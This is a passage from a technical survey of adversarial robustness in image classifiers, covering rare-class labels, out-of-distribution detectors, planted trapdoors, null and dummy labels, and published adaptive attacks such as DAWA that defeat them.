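Every method lost accuracy on common classes and gained it on rare ones. The net effect was positive on this test, where the eight rarest classes make up 80% of the images. The gain on rare classes came partly from better resistance to attack, not only from better recognition of clean images. Of the rare-class images that each network labelled correctly before the attack, about 27% stayed correct with plain adversarial training, 37% with balanced softmax and augmentation, and 47% with RobustLT added.

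At a ratio of 50, RobustLT still raised overall accuracy under AutoAttack, from 34.6% to 37.5%. But the trade-off between rare and common classes was steeper than in the table. Under PGD, accuracy rose 7.4 points on the eight rarest classes but fell from about 76% to 67% on the two most common. On a smaller network, ResNet-18, RobustLT added only 0.5 points overall and 1.0 on the rare classes.

### Into and out of rare classes

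These methods raise robust accuracy on rare classes, which is the share of attacked images that the model still labels correctly. In the table, the share of attacked images from the eight rarest classes with a wrong label fell from 89% to 68%, so the model still mislabels most of them.

Extra weight on rare (tail) classes probably causes attacks to move more inputs from common (head) classes into them. In Cho and colleagues' two-class model, an attack moves 3% of head inputs into the tail class with the boundary that adversarial training leads to, and 24% with the boundary midway between the classes, where balanced softmax aims to put it. If an attacker alters 500 head inputs and 100 tail inputs, rebalancing cuts the number of tail inputs labeled as head from 67 to 24 but raises the number of head inputs labeled as tail from 16 to 120.

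With ten classes, an attacked airplane might be labelled a car, which is another common class, or a ship, which is a rare one. Accuracy on the two most common classes fell from 82% to 67%, so more of their images were mislabelled, but none of these papers reports which labels those images received. A count of the labels assigned to each true class would show this, and the researchers already needed those labels to calculate accuracy.

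Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can concentrate on rare classes however seldom they occur, which is a good reason to weight all classes equally in a test. But an attacker may also want to give a common input a rare label, such as by making a car read a stop sign as an unusual warning sign. A decision boundary further from the rare classes should make this easier, but none of the five papers measures how often such an attack succeeds.

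## Is a rare or unseen label a useful warning sign?

A rare or unseen label is a useful warning only if attackers aren't trying to avoid one. In the invented example below, checking every input with a rare label finds attacks 57 times as often as checking random inputs. But about 94% of the inputs checked are harmless, the check misses 70% of attacks, and an attacker can avoid it by aiming for a common label. Scores that measure how unfamiliar an input looks have the same weakness. In an October 2026 test, a detector that combined three such scores flagged only 6% to 13% of attacked images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Attackers who also targeted the score got 86% to 99% of images past the detector with a wrong label. Traps planted in the network catch most attackers who don't know about them, but informed attackers completely evaded the original version and weakened a 2026 version for CLIP.

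### A million inputs

The simplest defence based on labels sends every input that receives a rare or unseen label to a second check, such as a slower model or a person. Its value depends heavily on how common attacks are. Suppose 1,000 of a system's million inputs are adversarial, and 30% of the adversarial inputs and 0.5% of the clean ones get such a label. The second check then receives 300 attacks and 4,995 clean inputs, so only 5.7% of the inputs it receives are attacks. The other 700 attacks pass unchecked.

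In general, the share of attacks among the checked inputs is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of all inputs that are adversarial, d is the share of adversarial inputs that get a rare label, and f is the share of clean inputs that do. Here d is 60 times f, so a rare label multiplies the odds of an attack by 60. But those odds start at 1 to 999, so they are still only about 1 to 17 afterwards. The rule does beat chance, since checking 5,295 inputs at random would find about five attacks.

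| Attacks per million inputs | Attacks checked | Clean inputs checked | Attacks as a share of checked inputs | Attacks that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 5,000 | 0.6% | 70 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 4,995 | 5.7% | 700 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,950 | 37.7% | 7,000 |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 4,500 | 87.0% | 70,000 |

When attacks are commoner, the check wastes less effort on clean inputs, but 70% of attacks still pass.

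The attacker can also change d. If attackers aim at common labels and only 0.5% of their inputs get a rare one, the check catches five attacks among 5,000 inputs, which is no better than chance, and misses 995. If every attack gets a common label, the check covers 4,995 clean inputs and no attacks. Common labels are also often easier targets, because the border between a common and a rare class usually lies close to the rare one. An attacker could also overload the check by sending 10,000 harmless photographs of zebras, which would nearly triple its work.

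Real rates can be much worse than the invented ones. For ReZSL on AWA2, at least 35.9% of attacked images of seen animals got an unseen label, compared with at most 15.2% of clean ones. If those limits were the true rates, the check would flag 359 of 1,000 attacks and about 152,000 of one million clean inputs. In the 2020 experiment, without an offset, only 7% to 9% of the images of seen animals that changed label moved to an unseen class.

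False alarms fall mainly on the rare classes. If the second check wrongly rejects 2% of the clean inputs it sees, it rejects about 100, all with rare labels. It therefore rejects some real zebras but almost no horses, even though developers usually add rare and unseen classes because they want the system to recognise them.

Counting labels may work better than checking each one. Without attacks, the example system would give about 5,000 rare labels per million inputs, varying by chance by about 70 either way. The 1,000 attacks raise the count to 5,295, which stands out if ordinary traffic is steady but does not show which inputs are attacks. Counting every label would also expose a universal perturbation that sends most images to one label, whether common or rare.

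### Answering "none of these"

Some systems can refuse to choose a label. Besides open-set recognition, there is the broader task of out-of-distribution detection, which means flagging any input unlike the training data. Both usually compute a score for how familiar the input looks and reject it if the score is below a threshold. The operator can set that threshold on clean data, for example so that it rejects 5% of familiar inputs. (The next section covers extra labels trained on attacked inputs.)

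The oldest common score is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class. Another is the energy, which uses the raw class scores z:

E(x) = −T · ln Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

T is a constant, set to 1 here. A higher energy means a less familiar input. The two scores can disagree, as in this invented example.

| Photograph | Horse score | Cow score | Zebra score | Highest probability | Energy |
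|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear horse | 7 | 2 | 1 | 99% | −7.0 |
| A blurred animal | 7 | 6.5 | 6 | 51% | −7.7 |
| A teapot | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 51% | −2.7 |

The blurred animal and the teapot have the same highest probability because it depends only on the differences between class scores. Their energies differ because energy also depends on how high the scores are.

Other detectors use the network's internal vectors, for example by measuring the distance from the input's vector to the nearest training examples. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals. The first is the energy, computed after subtracting each class's average score. The second estimates the smallest change to the internal vector that would erase the top class's lead over its rivals. The third compares the network's probabilities for the image with those for a flipped and a cropped copy. The method gives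 the most weight to whichever signal is most unusual for the input.

One study compared TriScore with 15 existing detectors on four networks trained on ImageNet. On unaltered photographs from other collections, the best detector, CADRef, had an average AUROC of 87%, against 83% for TriScore. New classes from the same collection can be harder to detect. In one open-set test on small photographs, all 16 detectors scored between 70% and 75%.

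Gursoy and Mansard then ran ten attacks on ImageNet photographs, targeting only the classifier, and measured how well each detector separated the attacked images from clean ones. Averaged over the attacks, the existing detectors scored between 47% and 71%, depending on the network, and TriScore between 62% and 72%. CADRef and two other detectors that rely on the geometry of the training images' vectors scored 26 to 28 points lower than in the test on unaltered photographs.

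An attacked image can look familiar to a network, because the attack can raise the score of a wrong class until the network assigns it high confidence. On ResNet-50, the energy score had an AUROC of 73.5% for detecting images altered by the one-step FGSM attack. For BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps, the AUROC was 44.3%, below the 50% expected from chance, so the attacked images tended to look more familiar than the clean ones.

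At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, TriScore flagged between 6.4% and 13.2% of the attacked ones. Flagging 5% of images at random would have caught 5% of the attacks. In the example with a million inputs, a detector with these rates would send 49,950 clean inputs and between 64 and 132 attacks to the second check. The rare-label rule finds more attacks and sends a tenth as many clean inputs.

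### When the attacker also targets the score

An attacker can lower a familiarity score so that the system rejects a valid input, or raise it so that the system accepts an input it should reject, such as a new kind of network intrusion. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) tests both attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, using 40 steps of PGD. The figures are AUROCs in per cent at a budget of 8/255.

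| Detector | Known images made to look unfamiliar | Unfamiliar images made to look known |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 27.9 | 3.8 |
| Energy | 20.8 | 3.2 |
| PRO | 56.0 | 10.5 |
| ROSS, using the highest probability | 52.3 | 52.7 |
| ROSS, using distance to the class border | 59.1 | 58.8 |

Without an attack, the highest probability scores about 89% to 94% on similar tests. At 3.8%, it ranks nearly every pair of images in the wrong order. PRO perturbs each input to lower its familiarity score before judging it. This helps when the attacker also lowers scores but does little when the attacker raises them, so testing against attacks in only one direction is not enough.

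Stoica and colleagues propose ROSS, which scores 25 noisy copies of the input and takes the median. It adds a bonus if the median is high and the copies' scores agree, because scores for unfamiliar inputs tend to vary more. ROSS gives similar results against attacks that make unfamiliar images look known and attacks that do the reverse, but they are not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-100 its variants scored below that, at 38% to 45%. More noise improves resistance to attack but worsens detection without one. Raising the noise level from 0.025 to 0.1 increased one variant's AUROC from 18.9% to 54.3% under the first kind of attack, but reduced it from 91.2% to 84.7% without an attack.

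Those attacks targeted the underlying score, not the median of the noisy copies. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS itself by averaging over noisy copies, which did slightly less damage. They argue that the underlying score gives the attacker a more precise gradient. But the test used only five copies and one budget, so the figures in the table are best read as upper limits.

Gursoy and Mansard gave an attacker full knowledge of TriScore. The attack took 40 steps of PGD at 4/255. Each step combined a direction that made the label wrong with one that made the image look more familiar, and a weight λ set the balance between them. At the best λ for each network, between 86% and 99% of images received a wrong label and escaped detection, with the threshold still set to flag 5% of clean images. Too high a λ made the attack ineffective, because it used up the allowed perturbation hiding images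 whose labels were still right. When λ was zero, the attack ignored the detector, and between 16% and 77% of images got through. The detector did better here than in the comparison of ten attacks, so its performance against unaware attackers varies greatly with the attack.

The same altered images also evaded five simpler detectors at least 99% of the time, although the attack had not targeted them. Gursoy and Mansard say that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows about it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already tested ten detection methods and found that none withstood an attacker who knew how the method worked.

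### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

It seems easier to notice that someone has altered a picture than to work out what it originally showed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are equivalent in one important sense. In the proof, a detector is a classifier that may also give the answer ⊥, meaning "rejected". It is robust on an image x with correct label y, up to distance ε, if

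f(x) = y, and f(x̂) is y or ⊥ for every x̂ within ε of x

The detector must label the clean image correctly, so it cannot succeed by rejecting everything. From any such detector, Tramèr builds an ordinary classifier with no option to reject:

1. Run the detector on the possibly altered image x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it does not reject, and return the label of that image.
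3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust on a photograph of a horse up to 8/255, and an attacker alters the photograph by at most 4/255. If the detector rejects the altered image, the search covers every image within another 4/255. It must find one the detector accepts, because the original photograph is in range. Any accepted image it finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original, so the detector can only have labelled it "horse". The classifier is therefore right on every photograph where the detector is robust, for changes up to half as large.

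The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust up to 4/255 becomes a detector for changes up to 8/255 if it rejects any image that has a differently labelled image within 4/255 of it. Suppose an image of a horse is altered by up to 8/255. Some image lies within 4/255 of both the original and the altered version, and the classifier must label it "horse". The detector therefore either rejects the altered image or labels it "horse" too. It may also reject some clean images, but only those on which the classifier was not robust.

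The rare-label rule is a detector if it rejects every input that receives a rare label. If it stopped every attack of up to 8/255 on a photograph of a horse, it could be used to label the horse correctly under every attack of up to 4/255. Sending some labels to a second check is unlikely to stop every such attack, because attacks can also change an image's label from one common class to another.

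Tramèr's proof leaves open the possibility that an efficient robust detector exists even where no efficient robust classifier does. This is because no known method can reliably carry out the search in step 2 when the detector is a neural network. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and at 4/255 each can take up to nine settings, so there are up to 9³⁰⁷² images to search.

The construction requires no extra training data, since it uses the finished detector as it is. This matters because current evidence suggests that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. Tramèr therefore argues that a claim to detect attacks at ε deserves as much doubt as a claim to classify attacked inputs correctly at ε/2.

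By that test, 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. One CIFAR-10 detector reported 75% accuracy against perturbations with an overall size of up to 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that size, 1.45. The best classifier at 1.45 reached 30%. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Certified defences matched the theory closely, with a certified classifier reaching 39% at 4/255 and a certified detector reaching 37% at twice that size, 8/255.

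Tramèr left open whether an efficient version of the construction exists, but thought one unlikely with this approach. The proof does not cover attacks that paste a visible patch onto an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not add up the way distances do. It also does not cover rejecting genuinely new inputs, since it concerns only altered versions of images that have a correct label.

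### Planted traps

A defender can also try to decide where attacks end up. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, train a network with deliberate weaknesses, called trapdoors, that are easier for an attack to find than the natural ones. A trap for the label "horse" works as follows:

1. Choose a faint pattern, such as a few small squares of random colour, and add it to training images of other classes.
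2. Train the network to label those images "horse" while still labelling unmarked images correctly.
3. Record the average internal vector of images with the pattern. This is the trap's signature.
4. Flag any new input labelled "horse" whose internal vector has a high cosine similarity to the signature.

An attack that searches for the easiest way to get an image labelled "horse" tends to find the shortcut the trap created, so its images resemble the signature. The owner can plant a trap for every label, so unlike the rare-label rule, this defence can also catch attacks aimed at common classes. Across four tasks, including traffic signs and faces, it detected more than 94% of images from six kinds of attack at a 5% false-alarm rate. Planting traps for all labels lengthened training by at most half. But these attackers did not know about the traps, and Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they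 have not proved that an attack will always follow one.

*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) showed how to evade the defense. While the image still has its correct label, the attack moves it towards a wrong one, leaving out the part of each step that would affect the image's similarity to the signature. Once the label is wrong, every step is used to reduce that similarity. At the original budget of 8/255, the detector's AUROC fell to 2%, and it caught no attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate. The work took two and a half hours. The attacker does not need to know the signature, because averaging the internal vectors of ordinary adversarial images gives a good estimate of it.

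Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness and more layers to the detector, changes that Carlini did not test. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) later attacked a version that ignores a random sample of neurons when it compares vectors. The attack evaded this version on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, and the defence's developers confirmed the result.

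Traps tied to particular labels do not suit CLIP, whose operator can change the label list at any time. *Backdoor as Probe*, from September 2026, plants a single probe that does not depend on the labels. Its developers ran PGD on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the average change this caused in the input to one layer of CLIP's image encoder. They kept only the part of that change along directions that clean images hardly use, and called it the trigger direction t. They then edited the layer's weights W, without any training:

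W′ = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖²

The edit adds a chosen output direction y in proportion to how far the layer's input points along t. The developers based y on the phrase "a white teapot", again restricting it to directions that clean images hardly use. An attacked image therefore produces a strong signal along y, while a clean one produces almost none. If the signal exceeds a fixed threshold, the defence perturbs the image to move its vector back towards the region typical of clean images. CLIP then classifies the perturbed image.

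The probe amplifies a change that attacks tend to cause anyway, rather than luring attacks as a trapdoor does. It also means the second check adds little time in normal use. A clean image takes 3.75 milliseconds on average, compared with 3.37 for plain CLIP, and an attacked one takes 57. The published average of 31 milliseconds assumes that half of all inputs are attacks. With one attack in a thousand, the average would be about 3.8.

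The defence raised average accuracy on 16 datasets from 1.0% to 52.3% against PGD at 1/255, but lowered clean accuracy from 63.6% to 61.1%. Its developers also tested an attack that tried to change the label while keeping the probe's signal below the threshold. On ImageNet, this attack cut the defence's accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%, compared with 0.3% for plain CLIP under attack. Giving ten times as much weight to evading the probe weakened the attack, and accuracy rose to 34.7%.

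This loss is smaller than the one trapdoors suffered, but the attack was also weaker. It used ten steps at 1/255, an eighth of the budget in the trapdoor attacks, and its objective covered the edited network and the probe but not the correction that follows. The informed attack that removed most of ATAC's accuracy went through ATAC's correction. An attack on the probe that also went through the correction would probably push accuracy below 27.2%.

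## Can extra labels created for adversarial inputs catch them?

Extra labels catch most adversarial inputs when the attacker ignores those labels, but far fewer when the attack is designed to avoid them. In a 2017 test on handwritten digits, a network with one extra label for tampered images flagged 98.5% of attacks computed on an ordinary network, but attacks computed on the protected network succeeded every time. DUCAT, a more elaborate defence from 2024, gives each class a second output and translates that output back into the class. It seemed to raise accuracy on attacked photographs to 59%, from 47% for the same training without extra classes. In March 2026, an attack that lowers both outputs of a class cut DUCAT's accuracy to 30%.

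### One null label

A null label is an extra output class that means "no decision" or "probably tampered with". Unlike a threshold on a familiarity score, it usually requires examples of attacks, so developers attack their own network and train it to give the null label to the resulting images.

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes the simplest version. It trains a network on clean images and attacks it. It then trains a second network on the clean images with their own labels and the images from every attack with one extra label. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, this lowered accuracy on clean images by only about 0.2 percentage points.

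A network that learns to reject every altered image may also reject clean images that differ slightly from its training data. For this reason, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, made the probability of the null label grow with the size of the perturbation:

1. Train the network briefly on clean images.
2. Attack a separate set of images, changing one pixel at a time until the label flips, and record how many pixels each image took. The null probability p for a perturbation of a given size is the share of images that flipped with a smaller one.
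3. Continue training. For each image, pick at random between the clean version and an attacked version with a random number of changed pixels. For an attacked version, divide the target label between the null label and the real classes.

If there are K real classes and the correct one would get a share q on a clean image, an attacked image gets

null label: p

correct label: q(1 − p)

each other label: (1 − q)(1 − p) / (K − 1)

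For digits, Hosseini and colleagues used q = 0.9. Suppose 60% of the images in step 2 flipped with fewer than 40 changed pixels. A "4" with 40 changed pixels then gets 0.60 for the null label and 0.36 for "4", and the other nine digits share the remaining 0.04.

The method is meant for online services that hide their weights, so Hosseini and colleagues tested only black-box attackers, who work from a substitute network. They counted a null answer as a failed attack. No attacked digit received a wrong digit label, whereas an ordinary classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 66% of digit images with a tenth of their pixels changed. On a set of 43 German traffic signs, attacks that changed a few pixels almost never worked, and attacks that changed every pixel slightly worked less than 10% of the time. Accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of ordinary networks, at 99.46% versus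 99.35% for digits and 97.37% versus 97.77% for signs.

On the traffic signs, the defense was weakest against moderate perturbations, with some images classified as the wrong sign. Images with small perturbations usually kept their correct label, and images with large ones got the null label.

These attackers were weak. They trained their substitutes on only 100 labelled digits or 150 labelled signs. Some could also query the real classifier, but it gave most of their attacked images the null label, so they learned little about its borders. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and van Dijk, 2020) tested nine defences against a much better equipped attacker, who has up to the whole training set and relabels it with the defence's answers, so that the substitute learns to copy the defence. Two of the nine defences can answer with a null label. One does so when several classifiers disagree,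 and the other when a statistical test on noisy copies of the image gives a suspicious result. Seven of the nine improved accuracy on attacked images by less than 25 percentage points over no defence.

### Null images that need no attack

A developer can also train a null label without running any attacks. Roos (2020) notes in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces* that an ordinary classifier must assign every possible image, even pure noise, to one of its classes. Each class therefore covers a huge region with few real examples, and its border with another class can pass very close to a real image. Training images labeled null should fill the empty space and push the real classes' borders inward.

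Roos used three kinds of null image for MNIST: random noise, the average of two different digits, and a digit cut into tiles and shuffled. Null images made up half of the training data. Roos trained 30 sets of networks with every combination of the three kinds and tested them on FGSM images. Each was computed on an ordinary network, using the smallest perturbation that changed that network's answer.

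Random noise alone helped little, because random points in a space with 784 dimensions almost never fall near a digit. Averaged digits worked much better. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so an attack that turns a "4" into a "9" produces grey pixels along the way, as does averaging a "4" and a "9". Networks trained on averaged digits made few errors for perturbations up to about ε = 0.6 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1), and those trained on shuffled digits made few errors above 0.5. Networks trained on both made almost no errors at any perturbation size, and their accuracy on clean digits stayed at about 99%.

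Most of the errors became refusals. The best networks gave the null label to nearly every image with a perturbation above ε = 0.1 (about 25/255), though a person could still read most of those digits. Their robust accuracy at that size would therefore be very low.

Roos computed every attack in a single step on a network trained without null images, and says that stronger methods such as PGD remain to be tested. The results therefore show which labels adversarial inputs receive when the attacker does not know that the null label exists.

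### An attacker who avoids the null label

On a network with a null label, an untargeted attack in its usual form succeeds when any score rises above the correct one. The null score qualifies, and it is often the easiest to raise, because the network learned to raise it on attacked images. An attacker who wants a real error needs a stricter condition:

max(z_y, z_null) < highest score among the other real classes

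where z_y is the score of the correct class. The attacker now has two scores to hold down instead of one.

A targeted attack avoids the null label without any redesign, because to have a "4" labelled "9", the attacker must raise the score for "9" above all the others, including the null score. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* used a targeted version of the C&W attack against the simple null label of 2017, rebuilt for MNIST. When the attack did not account for the defence, the network gave the null label to 98.5% of the attacked images and labelled half of the rest correctly, so fewer than one attack in a hundred worked. When the attack ran on the defended network, it succeeded on every image, and the average overall size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

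Hiding the weights from the attacker did not help either. The attacker trained a copy of the defence, including the null label, on half of the training data and used it to create adversarial images. These fooled the defender's network, trained on the other half, 98% of the time. The same procedure also worked 98% of the time on networks without a null label, and the average change to the images was only 4% smaller. This attacker had thousands of digits, compared with 100 in Hosseini and colleagues' test, and could make larger changes. Those two advantages probably explain much of the difference between the 98% success rate here and zero in that test, although the two null labels were also trained with different targets.

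On CIFAR-10, the simple null label failed even against an attacker unaware of the defense. Flagging 70% of the attacks meant also flagging 40% of the clean photographs.

A separate detector network gives no better protection than a null label, because an attacker can convert one into the other. If D(x) is the detector's output, positive for "tampered", the attacker defines an extra score

z_extra = (1 + D(x)) · maxⱼ zⱼ

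If the highest class score is 8, a D of 0.5 gives an extra score of 12, which wins, while a D of −0.5 gives 4, which loses. The combined system behaves like one classifier with a null label, so the targeted attack applies as before. The attack broke a separate detector on every MNIST image, with an average change of 2.31. Tramèr's proof gives a general reason to expect such failures, since a null label that stopped every attack up to 8/255 would imply a classifier that resists attacks up to 4/255.

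### DUCAT and the dummy classes

When a classifier assigns an adversarial input to a null label, it doesn't predict the input's true class. DUCAT (2024, revised 2025) tries to keep that prediction by giving every class its own extra label, called a dummy class. A network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 then has twenty outputs, including "horse" and "dummy horse". An attacked image of a horse should be classified as "dummy horse", which the system then reports as "horse".

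Ordinary adversarial training requires the network to put clean and attacked images of a horse in the same class. This lowers accuracy on clean images, and the network often still misclassifies the attacked ones. The DUCAT paper reports that up to 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images stayed misclassified across several methods of adversarial training. To avoid these problems, dummy classes let the network learn clean and attacked horses separately.

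The method adds little to the usual training:

1. Double the network's outputs from K to 2K, so that class y is paired with dummy class y + K.
2. Run ordinary adversarial training for most of the schedule, 105 of 130 epochs on CIFAR-10.
3. In the remaining epochs, attack each image with ten steps of PGD and train on both the clean and the attacked version. Split the target label between the two outputs of the pair.
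4. In use, find the highest of the 2K scores. If it belongs to a dummy class, report the real class paired with it.

If g is the index of the highest output, the reported label is g when g ≤ K and g − K when g > K.

The split in step 3 has two settings, β₁ and β₂. The label for a clean image puts a share β₁ on its real class and the rest on the dummy class, while the label for an attacked image puts a share β₂ on the dummy class and the rest on the real class. In the main experiments β₁ was 0.75 and β₂ was 1, so a clean horse was labelled 75% "horse" and 25% "dummy horse", and an attacked horse was labelled entirely "dummy horse".

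DUCAT's developers also tried hard labels, marking clean horses entirely as "horse" and attacked horses entirely as "dummy horse". The resulting network was surprisingly accurate on clean images and against PGD, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. They conclude that it had memorised the PGD images it trained on. With hard labels, the loss treats "horse" and "dummy horse" as no more related than "horse" and "truck". The network can do well in training by recognising the traces that ten steps of PGD leave in an image, but a different attack leaves different traces.

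The 75–25 split links each dummy label to its real label. On an unattacked image of a horse, a network that fits those targets exactly scores "dummy horse" only ln 3, or about 1.1, below "horse", and every other label much lower. Any attack that lowers the score for "horse" therefore tends to leave "dummy horse" on top, regardless of the traces the attack leaves. The protection against memorising was still only partial. When the developers began step 3 at epoch 100 instead of 105, accuracy under AutoAttack was up to 20 points lower than accuracy under PGD.

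In the published results on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, adding DUCAT to PGD adversarial training raised accuracy on clean images from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. Methods that raise one of these numbers usually lower the other. The extra outputs made each epoch about 13% longer on average. DUCAT did little for TRADES, another common form of adversarial training, where accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 47.62% to 48.17%.

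### Where an ordinary attack ends up

AutoAttack searches for an image on which some class scores higher than the correct one. DUCAT's decision rule also counts the paired dummy class as correct, so an attack that succeeds by AutoAttack's criterion can fail by DUCAT's. The next table shows this with invented scores for a photograph of a horse, in a system with two real classes.

| Version of the photograph | Horse | Cow | Dummy horse | Dummy cow | Highest output | Label reported |
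|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.5 | Horse | Horse (right) |
| After an ordinary attack | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | Dummy horse | Horse (right) |
| After an attack on both horse outputs | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 1.5 | Cow | Cow (wrong) |

The ordinary attack has lowered "horse" to 3.0, which is 1.5 below the highest rival, so it has succeeded by its own test. But that rival is "dummy horse", which the system converts to the right answer. The distance to an error is the higher horse output minus the higher cow output, 4.5 − 2.0 = 2.5, which is larger than the ordinary attack's measure suggests. In the last row this difference is 2.8 − 3.1 = −0.3, and the system reports a cow.

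The ordinary attack moves the image toward the dummy class because PGD, in raising the cross-entropy loss, pushes up each rival's score in proportion to that rival's current probability. As the first row shows, "dummy horse" has about 92% of the probability that is not on "horse" for the clean photograph, so it receives about 92% of the push. The attack then uses its budget to move the image into the dummy class, where it does no harm.

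Some published figures already suggested this problem. The C&W attack targets the highest-scoring rival class, which on these models is nearly always the dummy. DUCAT kept 73.03% accuracy under C&W, far more than its 62.71% under PGD with the same number of steps. It also kept 6.74% accuracy at a budget of 32/255, where ordinary adversarial training fell to 0.39%. Its developers interpret this as a sign that the defence generalises to larger attacks, but the same result would also appear if some attacks stopped in a dummy class however large the budget.

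DUCAT's developers also tested a targeted attack, running ten steps of PGD towards a randomly chosen wrong class. DUCAT's accuracy was 70.23%, compared with 65.10% under the untargeted version, and they concluded that the untargeted attack was the greater danger. But each image had only one random target, while a determined attacker would try all nine wrong classes and keep whichever worked. Under the same targeted attack, ordinary adversarial training scored 73.02%, almost three points more than DUCAT, although its accuracy on clean images was six points lower.

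They also argue that full access to a network covers its weights, structure, gradients and training data, but not the final translation from dummy to real class, which happens outside the network. They add that a developer could shuffle the order of the dummy classes to hide which real class each one belongs to. Shuffling is unlikely to hide this for long. An attacker with the weights could run a few clean horse images through the network and note which output regularly comes second. That output would be the paired dummy, because the labels for clean images give it a 25% share.

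### An attack that matches the decision rule

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, designed an attack around the rule that DUCAT applies. It succeeds only when

max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < highest score among all the other outputs

The other outputs include the dummies of other classes, since landing in "dummy cow" also produces the wrong label "cow". To get there, DAWA raises a loss with two parts:

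L = α · CE(z, y) + (1 − α) · CE(z, y + K)

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z_{y+K})))

CE is the cross-entropy loss for a given label, so the first part pushes down the real class and the second pushes down its dummy. The weight α sets the balance between them at each step, and c sets how sharply α changes. With c = 2, close to the value that worked best against DUCAT with PGD adversarial training, α is 0.90 on the clean horse in the table, so the attack mostly pushes down "horse". After the ordinary attack has lifted "dummy horse" to the top, α is 0.05 and the attack pushes down almost only the dummy. A hard switch between the two parts weakened the attack.

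At c = 1, apart from one rescaling step, the gradient of the loss is the same as that of PGD on a network that adds the probabilities of "horse" and "dummy horse" and outputs the sum as "horse". DAWA is therefore close to an ordinary attack on the complete system, including the translation step. The rescaling divides all scores by the gap between the top two, which avoids the vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein had found in PGD.

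DAWA lowered DUCAT's accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900. After 100 steps, DUCAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 32.01%. A longer version with 1,000 steps, which also targets particular wrong classes, cut it to 29.52%. Yu and colleagues tested six DUCAT models, built on three forms of adversarial training and two datasets. The other two forms are MART, which gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong, and Consistency-AT, which trains the network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of an image. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at 8/255, with the longer version of DAWA in the last column.

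| Dataset | Adversarial training | Without DUCAT, AutoAttack | With DUCAT, AutoAttack | With DUCAT, DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 46.74 | 58.61 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 46.70 | 50.18 | 39.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency-AT | 47.72 | 57.18 | 31.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 25.02 | 25.20 | 10.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 25.00 | 27.44 | 17.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency-AT | 25.39 | 25.66 | 14.21 |

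In all six cases, accuracy with DUCAT under DAWA is 7 to 17 points lower than accuracy without DUCAT under AutoAttack. The comparison is only indicative, because the models faced different attacks and Yu and colleagues did not run DAWA on the models without dummy classes. It probably still holds. Without a dummy class, DAWA's loss reduces to that of an earlier attack which, according to Yu and colleagues, lowers accuracy about as much in 100 steps as AutoAttack does. DAWA should therefore not bring accuracy without DUCAT much below the AutoAttack figure.

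On CIFAR-10, the order of the models also reversed. The model that gained most from DUCAT under AutoAttack did worst under DAWA, and MART, which had gained least, did best. One would expect this if much of the gain came from attacked images that had merely stopped in a dummy class.

DUCAT's gain in accuracy on clean images is real, since measuring it involves no attack. However, an attack can overturn a larger share of the network's correct answers. With PGD adversarial training alone, 56% of the images that the network labelled correctly stayed correct under attack, but with DUCAT only 33% did. DUCAT's developers do not appear to have replied to DAWA. Yu and colleagues did not try training the dummy classes on images from an attack like DAWA, which would be an obvious next step. Such training would have to keep both outputs of a pair high at once, which is close to what ordinary adversarial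 training does with a single output, and it might lose much of the gain in clean accuracy.

### Training and proofs that use the right condition

Some work on extra labels avoids the mismatch by attacking the system's real decision rule from the start. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw (2019) adapted PGD and DeepFool to classifiers that may abstain, so that the attack no longer stops when an image reaches the abstain region. The simplest defence compared was an adversarially trained classifier that abstains on any input within a set distance of a class boundary. Laidlaw's method, CARL, learns the classifier and the abstain region together, and was more accurate and more robust against these attacks than the simple defence.

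Extra labels can also be part of a certified defence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) treats an attacked image as safe against a wrong class k if

max(z_y, z_a) > z_k

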